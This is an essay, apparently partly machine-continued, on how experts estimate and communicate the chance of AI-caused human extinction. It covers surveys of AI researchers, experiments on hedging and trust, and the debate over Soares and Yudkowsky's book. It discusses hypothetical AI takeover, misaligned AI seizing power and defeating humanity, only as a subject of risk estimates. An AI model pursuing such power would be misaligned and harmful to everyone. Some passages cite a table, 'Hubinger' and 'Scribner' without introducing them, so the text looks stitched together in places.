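One person's p(doom) can be eccentric, which is a reason to ask many people. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. The group randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answers were a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause it, a 5% chance that they would cause it within the next 100 years, and a 10% chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

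The median is the middle answer, so half of the researchers gave 5% or more to the first question and half gave 5% or less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* sums up the headlines of January 2024 as "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance", which is a broader claim than the median supports.

The third median is strange because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across wordings and unreliable as forecasts.

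If the risk is constant over time, 5% over 100 years is about 0.5% per decade, so Hubinger's figure is at least twenty times the survey's. The gap could be much smaller, since respondents may think most of the risk falls in the next few decades.

Several researchers complained that the survey invited alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out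 the main conferences on AI ethics.

Dietterich's point about assumptions doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which mention only future AI advances or future advanced AI systems. Van Erven's criticism applies to the two that don't name a cause, but the omission probably didn't inflate the answers, because the third question named a cause and produced the highest median.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, has mostly addressed the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so unconcerned researchers did not quit in large numbers when extinction came up. Those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%.

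This last result is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that the question's wording swayed the answers, because people who have barely considered a question are probably the most likely to be influenced by how it is phrased. Whether people who write "5%" mean something far smaller is a separate dispute about answer formats.

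Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other risks, so "risk of extinction" can misdescribe what they had in mind.

The 272 experts in the table come from a newer survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In the chart that Scribner reproduces, they also gave a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm from false information by 2030. Hardly anyone expects false information to wipe out humanity within a few years, so they must have been estimating something much broader than extinction. Their 21.5% therefore doesn't show that expert alarm has quadrupled since 2023. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024, which would allow a fairer comparison, but had not released the results when Grace wrote the reply.

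### Words from speakers, numbers for listeners

Research on other subjects suggests why the public rarely heard such figures from company heads before. People prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. In Erev and Cohen's 1990 study of basketball forecasts, most of the experts preferred to describe the chances in words, while most of the people who had to act on their forecasts wanted numbers. Numbers help people make decisions, but a vague phrase is harder to hold against the person who used it. Coxon described something similar at the AI companies. He said executives phrase their fears "to sound sensible" in the press and express them more openly in private.

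Listeners want precision only as far as the subject allows it. According to the *congruence principle*, which Budescu and Wallsten set out in 1995, a statement should be as precise as knowledge of its subject can be. "One in 1,000" suits a lottery with 1,000 tickets, but "73.4%" would be absurdly precise for whether a friend will like a film, where "probably" is a better fit.

Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe rely far more on judgment than the odds of a lottery do. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish this from 1 in 1,000. "Around 20%" avoids this problem because readers understand a round number as approximate. Hubinger's ">10%" is even less precise, since it covers everything from 10 to 100%, so false precision is a fairer criticism of the headlines that changed it to "10%" than of his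 post.

Giving a range is another way to follow the principle. Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) found that people judging forecasts of company earnings tended to find a range more credible than a single figure, apparently because they knew that earnings are uncertain. But a range can be too wide to be useful. Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked people to choose between two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". Most preferred the first, even after learning that the true number was 159.

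If a writer's estimate runs from 5 to 30%, giving that range is probably better than saying "about 15%". A range of 0 to 100% is honest but useless. The finding about earnings forecasts may be weaker for AI, because investors can check a company's forecast against its results a few months later, and nobody can do that with a forecast of extinction.

### Are the estimates too weak to publish?

Six days after Hubinger's post, Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, called such figures "wildly irresponsible". Gold argues that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, yet most people who hear "10%" from a company's alignment science lead will assume that it is an expert estimate based on evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from.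 Gold accepts that private probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, and wants researchers to keep warning the public, but without made-up numbers.

Hinton gives a probability of catastrophe, but he conceded to CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess".

AI Impacts answers that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or rush it is already guessing how dangerous it is, and the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The alternative in Gold's post, "of course AI poses serious risks", is also an estimate. Leaving out the number doesn't make it better founded, and readers can't tell whether "serious" means 0.1% or 40%.

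Gold is right that these forecasts get almost no feedback. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% and another at 1%, so they give survival probabilities of 90% and 99%. If humanity survives the decade, that result favours the second researcher by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which barely helps to settle who was right. But describing the chance as a "serious risk" has the same problem, because the phrase fits survival and extinction equally well.

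The better argument against numbers is that they can lose their qualifications when other people repeat them, while a vague word still looks vague. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and those words were among the first to be dropped when others repeated the estimate. AInauten's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* remarks that such gut estimates look like measurements in a screenshot.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction scenario is absurd but accepts that Coxon is in a position to say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Hubinger's post likewise contains both a forecast and a claim about what insiders believe. It is excellent evidence that senior people at Anthropic think AI could kill everyone, which matters to the public even if the 10% is worthless as a forecast. AI Impacts defends its survey partly on this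 ground, since people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried.

On balance, the case for publishing is stronger, provided that writers present the figures as evidence of what people believe. "Half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or more" is a fact about a survey, and "there is a 5% chance" is not. A writer who gives a personal estimate can make its status just as plain:

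> My guess is that there is a 10 to 30% chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2036 if governments pass no new laws. Nobody has data on such an event, so this range is a judgement.

The figures are invented, but the two sentences state whose estimate it is, what event it covers, by when, under what assumption and on what basis. They shouldn't be much longer. Wennerberg complained that Shlegeris, unlike Hubinger, had buried the threat "within paragraphs of dry qualifiers".

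## Whether admitting uncertainty lowers credibility

Experiments on health, climate and official statistics suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a source very little on average. The effect varies widely between kinds of admission and between readers. The sample estimate of a 10 to 30% chance of extinction came with one such admission: "Nobody has data on such an event." A campaigner might cut that sentence for fear that readers will stop trusting the source.

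### Four kinds of stated uncertainty

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, distinguish four kinds of uncertainty that a message can state: deficient, technical, scientific and consensus. The table uses plainer names and adds invented examples about AI.

| Kind | What the writer admits | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in knowledge | Nobody has found out something relevant. | "Nobody knows how to check reliably what goals an advanced AI system has." |
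| Numerical margin | A figure is imprecise. | "I put the chance of catastrophe by 2040 at 5 to 20%." |
| Provisional science | Later research may overturn the claim. | "This is the best judgement anyone can make today, but it may change." |
| Expert disagreement | Experts or studies conflict. | "Some AI researchers expect humans to lose control of AI, and others think this very unlikely." |

One warning can contain all four, but each implies something different. A gap suggests that more research would help, while a disagreement suggests that some of the experts are wrong.

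In its broad sense, "epistemic uncertainty" covers all four, but some researchers use it only for stated gaps and the provisional nature of science.

These admissions also differ from single words such as "might". *The effects of lexical and discourse-based hedging in news stories* uses the term *lexical hedging* for such words and *discourse-based hedging* for disclosures of a weakness or limit in the evidence. Most of the experiments on trust concern disclosures.

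### The pooled results

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies that compared a message admitting uncertainty with one that didn't. It found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect.

Five of the 28 studies did find an effect. If admitting uncertainty never affected trust and every study used the usual 5% threshold, only one or two would have found an effect by chance. Admitting uncertainty therefore probably does matter in some situations, but there are few clues in the pooled studies as to which, because an exploratory comparison of subgroups found no differences.

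Many of the studies were also flawed. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 18 of the 28 control texts also expressed some uncertainty, with words such as "about" or "maybe". That makes them more like the texts they were compared with, so an effect is harder to find. But Dries and colleagues got the same null result from the seven studies without major faults of this kind. Seven studies could easily miss a small effect, but their results make a large one unlikely.

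All but one of the experiments used fictitious texts, and nearly all measured trust straight after reading. They provide little evidence about whether readers lose trust in a campaign group they already know when it admits uncertainty month after month.

In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled 43 articles and analyzed each type of uncertainty separately. They classed both gaps in knowledge and provisional science as "epistemic" uncertainty. The table gives each effect as d, with its 95% confidence interval.

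| Kind of uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (gaps, provisional science) | +0.09 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.10) |
| Expert disagreement | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) |
| Technical (numerical margins) | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.02) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |

These effects are tiny, and none of the three kinds of uncertainty clearly changed what people intended to do.

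Hearing that experts disagree can reasonably make readers less convinced of a claim, even if they still think its source is honest and competent. A campaigner who checks only whether readers still trust the organisation would miss this change.

Guo and colleagues' largest effect on attitudes, −0.15 for numerical margins, comes from only three studies. It also conflicts with Gustafson and Rice's review of 68 experiments, in which margins had only positive effects or none. Gustafson and Rice counted results without estimating their size, and the two reviews selected their studies differently, so neither resolves the conflict. The reviews agree more closely about presenting uncertainty as disagreement among scientists, which never had a positive effect in Gustafson and Rice's review and accounted for most of the negative effects they found.

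The effect may also depend on the subject. In Guo and colleagues' data, admitting uncertainty slightly lowered credibility in health (d = −0.08) but had no clear effect in technology or the environment. That is mildly encouraging for AI, although the technology studies covered topics such as nanotechnology and gene editing, which few people expect to cause human extinction.

Pooling results has limits when studies don't measure the same thing. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 different measures of uncertainty in 58 studies. The experiments are therefore worth examining individually, especially those that seem to contradict each other.

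### Cancer news and vaccine news

The results most favourable to admitting uncertainty come from news about cancer research. In *Simplifying Science*, Jensen (2007) gave 910 students one of five versions of such news, which differed in how much uncertainty they contained and whether it came from the scientists who had done the research or from outsiders. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when an article contained more uncertainty and the scientists who had done the research admitted it themselves.

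The admissions of uncertainty increased trust but had no effect on how expert the scientists and journalists seemed, according to a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes earlier research in which discussing uncertainty made a source seem more honest to 66% of participants, but notes that some people may also think such a source less competent.

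A later experiment with 1,082 people found less support for hedging itself (Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, 2011, *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*). Hedged articles made readers less fatalistic about cancer but did not change their trust in the medical profession. That trust rose when the article mentioned a second researcher who had no part in the study.

The two experiments measured trust in different people, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on who should voice the doubts. When an outsider points out a weakness, the researcher who left it out may look careless, while the profession looks willing to check its own work. For AI, this would suggest that a laboratory or campaign group best protects its own reputation by admitting weaknesses itself.

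An experiment on vaccine news had the opposite result. In early April 2021, as COVID-19 vaccines were becoming widely available in the United States, researchers gave American adults a news article about early vaccine research. Some versions hedged the scientific claims, and some also mentioned that the research was a preprint, a paper that other scientists have not yet reviewed. Readers of the hedged versions trusted the scientists and the reporting less, viewed the vaccine less favourably and were less inclined to get it. Mentioning that the research was a preprint made no difference, probably because few readers knew what the term meant.

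The damage was limited to roughly half the sample, the people with a low or moderate liking for information about scientific uncertainty. In a similar experiment on a health topic with lower stakes, hedging lowered trust among about 20% of readers, raised it among another 20% and did not change it among the rest. The average effect can therefore be zero even when some readers lose trust and others gain it.

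Several differences could explain why hedging hurt vaccine news and not cancer news. Readers of the vaccine article faced a decision within days, and the uncertainty was about whether people without side effects were protected, which was directly relevant to that decision. Readers of cancer research rarely have to act on it. The pandemic had also made vaccines a political issue. These are guesses made after seeing the results, and *Navigating doubt* (2026) notes that little research directly compares different sources of uncertainty.

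Like vaccine news, a warning about AI is usually meant to get readers to do something. Hedging in the vaccine article weakened the case for the remedy, but a writer who says "we don't know how likely this is" about an AI catastrophe weakens only the case for the threat. Doubt about the threat may put readers off less, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### A range or a bare admission

How a text admits uncertainty matters more than how much uncertainty it admits, at least for official statistics. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. In the unemployment text, one group read only that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the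 figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

| Text added to the figure | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| A range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| A bare admission | 3.51 | 4.19 |

When people were given a range, the small drop in their trust in the number was not statistically significant. Admitting uncertainty without giving a range lowered trust in both the number and its source. Across all four online experiments, such an admission reduced trust in the numbers by d = 0.55 and trust in the source by d = 0.21. A range reduced them by d = 0.15 and d = 0.03, and the second drop is indistinguishable from zero.

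Lower trust in a number can be reasonable. Readers who had assumed that officials count the unemployed exactly ought to trust the figure less once they learn otherwise, and van der Bles and colleagues say much the same. But the larger drop in trust when the uncertainty was described in words instead of as a numerical range looks like an overreaction. The range for unemployment was only about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" puts no limit on the error, so a reader could imagine one of 30%.

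Readers also have trouble judging how wide a range is. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make the number seem more uncertain. Without something to compare it with, people apparently noticed that there was a range but couldn't tell whether it was wide. If this holds for AI, "5 to 20%" and "1 to 50%" may look equally uncertain unless the writer adds that the second range is too wide to be much use.

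The mildest hedges, "estimated" before an unemployment figure and "around" before a migration figure, neither reduced trust nor made the number seem less certain. Putting "an estimated" before a p(doom) therefore protects the writer from criticism without making readers aware of the uncertainty.

To see whether this held outside a survey, the researchers tested 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Some readers saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, some as "an estimated 3.9%", and others as an estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty in the range, but neither the word "estimated" nor the range changed their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. The test didn't include the bare admission of uncertainty, so we can't tell from it whether that lowers trust as much in real news as in the surveys.

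Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. Saying that the number was uncertain, without giving a range, lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. The pattern was the same as before, but the effects were much smaller. The researchers could detect the loss of trust in the source only because their sample was so large.

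Their second study is more useful for AI because it included a forecast. In it, 2,309 British adults saw a figure for daily COVID-19 deaths, either for the past week or for the coming one. When the figure had no caveat or came with a range, people thought the forecast was less certain than the past figure but trusted it no less. Saying that the figure was uncertain, without giving a range, again reduced trust in the numbers for both past and future deaths, but this time had no effect on trust in the source.

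So people seem to forgive forecasters for being unsure. However, this forecast was for only a week ahead, and anyone could check the models behind it a few days later.

### Best cases and worst cases

A forecast about the next century is closer to the problem facing writers on AI risk. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, gave a representative sample of 1,174 Americans a prediction about sea level. One group read that the sea would rise about 4 feet in 100 years. A second also read a worst case, and a third read a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

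Giving readers the full range of predicted sea-level rise, from best case to worst case, instead of a single estimate increased the share with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Giving the worst case alone produced no such gain. Howe reports in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that readers of the full range also considered rising seas a more serious problem, even though the range included the best case.

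In the unemployment and COVID-19 experiments, ranges never raised trust. The time span may explain the difference. Howe argues that people know nobody can predict the future exactly, just as they expect tomorrow's temperature to differ a little from the weather report. A single figure may therefore sound overconfident when it predicts the sea level in a century, but not when it reports last month's unemployment, which sounds like a count. By that reasoning, adding a range should raise trust in a forecast like "superhuman AI will arrive in 2031" more than it does for most statistics.

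Half of Howe and colleagues' respondents then read another passage, which said that storm surges could worsen the effects of rising seas "in unpredictable ways". This lowered high trust to 4.9 points below the level among people who had read only the single estimate.

Howe and colleagues attribute the fall in trust to uncertainty without limits. That may be right, and it fits the poor results of bare admissions of uncertainty. But the passage also introduced a new danger, that storms would grow more intense and drive seawater farther inland. Some readers may have trusted the scientists less because the message had become more alarming.

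Warnings about AI often take the form that did not help, an expected outcome followed by the worst case. Adding the best case is harder than it was for sea level. All three figures in the climate text described the same thing, a rise in the sea, and even the best case was a rise. With AI, the best case may be that no catastrophe happens at all, and "between no deaths and eight billion" is hardly a range. Dates are easier. "Most likely around 2035, but possibly as early as 2029 or as late as 2060" has the same form as the climate forecast. (The dates are invented.)

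### What the reader already believes

*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested whether the same admission of uncertainty could gain trust from some readers and lose it from others. The first, with 601 American participants, dealt with COVID-19 vaccines, and the second, with 1,001 participants, dealt with extreme weather.

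In the second experiment, people first said how much they agreed that extreme weather had become more common in the United States since 1900. They then read either that hurricanes had become more frequent or that they hadn't, with or without an explanation of why the evidence was uncertain. Some believers and some doubters therefore read evidence that supported their view, while others read evidence against it.

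Without any mention of uncertainty, people trusted what they agreed with. When the text did mention uncertainty, this tendency nearly disappeared. The estimated effect of the admission on trust in the information was

$$\text{change in trust} = 0.02 - 0.40\,C$$

$C$ is how well the evidence fitted the reader's beliefs, in standard deviations from the average. Admitting uncertainty lowered trust by 0.38 standard deviations among readers whose $C$ was one standard deviation above average, and raised it by 0.42 among those one below. It had almost no effect at the average, so a study that pooled all readers would also show almost no effect.

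Dries and colleagues' explanation is that admitting uncertainty brings unwelcome evidence closer to what readers already think and moves welcome evidence further away. A second set of answers supports this, since people also rated unwelcome evidence as more consistent with their own views when it came with an admission of uncertainty.

In the 2020 experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, however, people who disliked immigration reacted to uncertainty about migration figures in the same way as people who favoured it. Dries and colleagues suggest this was because the figures themselves weren't controversial enough, since prior attitudes hardly affected whether people trusted them. That seems reasonable, because a reader can dislike immigration without objecting to the number 101,000, whereas someone who doubts that the weather is changing cannot be neutral about a text saying that it is.

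A text saying that AI may well kill everyone is of the second sort. If the results carry over, admitting uncertainty should raise trust among many of the voters who don't expect AI to drive humanity extinct, and lower it among people who are already worried. Campaigners who test their drafts on supporters would then underestimate how much hedges help with other readers, because supporters are the readers most likely to dislike them.

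People who read that hurricanes had become more frequent believed it less when the text admitted uncertainty, whatever they had thought beforehand. So admitting uncertainty may lead a doubter to trust the writer more but believe the claim less. That suits an organisation that expects to address the same doubters for years, but not a one-off advertisement.

### When a confident claim turns out wrong

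Most of these experiments end before events can contradict a source, which favours confident sources. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) added a contradiction in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They showed 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then gave everyone conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further, by d = 0.34.

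An experiment with 800 people supports the same conclusion. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had a fictitious health authority announce that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, then change that finding. Trust held up better if the authority had mentioned uncertainty at the start.

Neither effect requires the admission to raise trust immediately. Admitting uncertainty lowers credibility only a little, and it protects credibility only if the claim turns out to be wrong.

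Warnings about extinction from AI contain many smaller claims that can be proved wrong in public, such as a date for superhuman AI or a forecast of mass unemployment by a certain year. A campaign that stated such a date as fact would have to explain the error if the prediction failed. One that gave a range would have less to explain, provided that its audience remembered the range.

### How far this applies to AI

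No published experiment seems to have varied only the hedges in a text about AI risk. The closest studies each differ from that design in some way.

Johanna's frightening article was less credible than the others, but it also differed from them in emotion and content, so any hedges may not explain the gap. Kestin and Soares found that people at Harvard who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in them. But everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't show how a more or less hesitant speaker would have done. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read different passages: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario, a warning mainly about other technologies, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The passages also differed in author, subject and style,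 so a difference in reactions couldn't be attributed to hedging.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested what happens to a text when AI models pass it on to one another. People found both a hedged and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners more credible after the models had passed them on. Trust rose by about 0.7 points out of seven for one text and 1.2 for the other. The models apparently made the hedged text more assertive, but trust in the assertive text rose too, so losing the hedges can't be the whole explanation. Smoother writing may account for much of the increase. This matters for writing about AI risk because readers who get a warning through a chatbot's summary may never see its qualifications.

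The rest of the evidence has to come from research on other subjects, which differ from AI risk in one important way. An AI catastrophe would be a unique event, while most of the figures in the trust experiments were measurements, such as the number of unemployed people, or forecasts from tested models. The range around an unemployment figure comes from a statistical method, so a reader who trusts the range is trusting the method. A range around a p(doom) is one person's judgement of how far off their own estimate might be. It may keep readers' trust just as well, because it looks the same, but part of that trust would be undeserved unless the writer said where the range came from.

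The second mismatch is expert disagreement, which plays almost no part in unemployment figures but is central to the argument about AI. It is also the kind of uncertainty that has been found to damage credibility most. Leaving it out would be dishonest, so a writer has to decide how to describe it. The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues cites research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. Sources were seen as less credible when half the experts said studies showed a link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain.

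It would be false to write that AI experts "agree that nobody knows", even to protect credibility, because many are confident either that catastrophe is coming or that it isn't. It is better to report how the answers divided in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which puts numbers on the disagreement. It is unknown whether readers would react to those numbers as they do to a quarrel between experts or as they do to a numerical margin of error.

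The experiments do give fairly consistent grounds for avoiding one sentence:

> We might be wrong about all of this.

It is a bare admission. It puts no limit on the error and gives no reason for it, much like the statements that did worst in the tests on statistics and sea level. A writer could replace it with something like this, in which the figures are again invented:

> Nobody has built a system this capable, so nobody can test our estimate. We put the chance that humans lose control of AI by 2040 at 5 to 20%. Some researchers we respect put it below 1%.

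The first sentence gives a reason for the uncertainty. Dries and colleagues' 2025 experiments offer some support for this. The admissions of uncertainty in them came with reasons, and readers whose beliefs were about as consistent with the evidence as the average reader's lost no trust overall. However, the topics differed too much from unemployment to attribute this result to the reasons alone. The second sentence sets bounds, and the third admits the disagreement in the writer's own voice, as Jensen's trusted scientists did with their doubts.

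Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by editing one AI article into several versions, as Hou and colleagues did. An experiment on hedging would need five versions, one with no admission of uncertainty and one for each of the four kinds. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 between any two versions would require about 7,850 people in all, and more if the researchers wanted to compare believers with doubters. The experiment should measure belief in the claim and support for a policy as well as trust.

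## The case for stating the conclusion without qualifiers

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that people who fear an AI catastrophe usually say far less than they believe. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urges them to state their conclusion plainly, even to politicians. His argument has four main premises:

1. Listeners pick up social cues. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners tend to treat the belief as shameful. If the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously.
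2. The concern is respectable, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI laboratories and some of the most cited researchers share it.
3. Many speakers still swap their real worry for one that sounds more acceptable, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
4. The swap does harm. It uses up the listener's attention and arouses suspicion, because modest proposals don't fit a fear that everyone will die.

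To support the third premise, Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest claim anyone made was that AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years. The guests had misjudged their listener, but the official already held this belief, so the story doesn't show that plain speaking changes minds.

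The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, is better evidence. Before publication they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, but five out of seven is still impressive for a book with that title. However, nobody sent the same professionals a more cautious version, so they may have responded to the arguments or the timing rather than the bluntness.

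The evidence for the fourth premise is harder to interpret. SB 1047 was a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatens extinction, but they didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill. Soares admits that the veto fits two explanations. He thinks politicians saw the bill as red tape for an ordinary industry because nobody had told them about the real danger. A friend who helped draft it concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial.

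In the discussion below the essay, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack. Soares recalled telling the drafters much the same, that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate. So they disagree mainly about whether passing the bill or improving the debate matters more.

### Tone, topic and probability

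"Courage" could refer to how a speaker sounds, what subject they raise, or how likely they say the disaster is. These can vary independently.

| Sentence | Tone | Topic | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, and no company has the right to take it." | Confident | Extinction | 20% |
| "I know this sounds mad, but I'm almost sure that AI will kill everyone." | Apologetic | Extinction | Near certainty |
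| "AI will help terrorists make biological weapons." | Confident | Weapons | Near certainty |

Soares's premise about social cues concerns tone, but he writes in his notes that he is mainly asking for courage in content, meaning that speakers name what they think is the real problem. He accepts that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash, and suggests telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me" before stating the belief.

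The case for stating the conclusion plainly doesn't depend on a high probability of catastrophe. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by the MIRI researcher Max Harms, quotes a philosophy blogger who puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. The blogger calls that figure insane, tells readers they are more likely to die this way than in a car crash, and wants the world to do much more about the risk. In an interview for KERA's *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025), Soares made a similar point about other people's estimates when he said that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing.

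Soares suspects that people in AI safety argue so much about whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they sound unsure of everything when an official asks. Both camps may be quite confident that the race to superintelligence is reckless, and he wants them to start by saying so. Shlegeris doubts that many people hesitate for this reason.

Shlegeris also objects to treating a disputed belief as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and will find it harder to ask why anyone would believe it. He signals which claims are easier to accept. For example, people need less persuading that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take what belongs to humans. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. Given that concession, the premise about social cues supports only the modest rule that speakers should not sound ashamed.

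Choosing a milder topic can fail even as a tactic. One commenter had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, hoping to recruit people through their other worries about AI. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, and nobody took it up. This is a single attempt, but it failed even though the audience was sympathetic to the milder topic.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

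The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains an "if" but no "probably". Soares told KERA that the publisher wanted the subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all, and that he and his co-author Yudkowsky fought for the conditional "would" because humanity can still change course. Penguin's British edition uses neither word in its subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI".

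The title also drops a condition. The book claims that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding. A safe superintelligence built with a much better method would disprove the title but not this claim. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes the passage containing the condition, which continues "We do not mean that as hyperbole", and describes such absolute statements as off-putting.

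Under those conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of the outcome but not of how it would happen. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes them as calling it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, while admitting that they don't know how it would do so. *Resources for Part II*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's extinction story "isn't a prediction". Soares compares this to chess computers, whose wins become easier to predict as they improve, even though their next move becomes harder to predict.

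The chess comparison supports the claim that a hostile superintelligence would win, but not the claim that a superintelligence would be hostile or indifferent to us, since programmers build chess computers to beat their opponents. The book argues for the second claim separately, and critics have concentrated on it.

Harms defends the title differently, saying it is a claim about the world, not an instruction to be more than 90% confident in that claim. He even thinks non-experts are making a mistake if this one short book leaves them as pessimistic as its authors. That is sensible advice to readers but a weak defence of the title. People normally take an unqualified statement to mean that the speaker is sure, and someone who sees only the cover can't know they are supposed to believe it less firmly than it sounds.

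#### How much of the dispute is about the conditions?

Part of the gap between the book and its critics disappears once both answer the same question. The blogger's 2.6% comes from multiplying five estimates:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

These are, in order, the chances that someone builds AI capable of seizing power, that ordinary training fails to align it, that better methods fail too, that humanity doesn't shut it down after near misses, and that it can then defeat us.

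The book's claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods. That makes the chance of anyone building it irrelevant, along with the chances that better methods or a shutdown would save us. If the two remaining estimates, for ordinary training failing and for AI being able to win, stay the same, the blogger's answer to the book's question is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. That is about nine times the published figure, but still far below the certainty that "everyone dies" implies.

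#### Reviewers who accept the warning but not the certainty

Several reviewers who reject the book's certainty still want people to read it. Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, was not persuaded of its thesis but would happily recommend it to a lay audience. Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, says the same in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Bayesian Investor's *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) calls the book "implausibly certain of doom" but says its warnings about what is possible should worry us.

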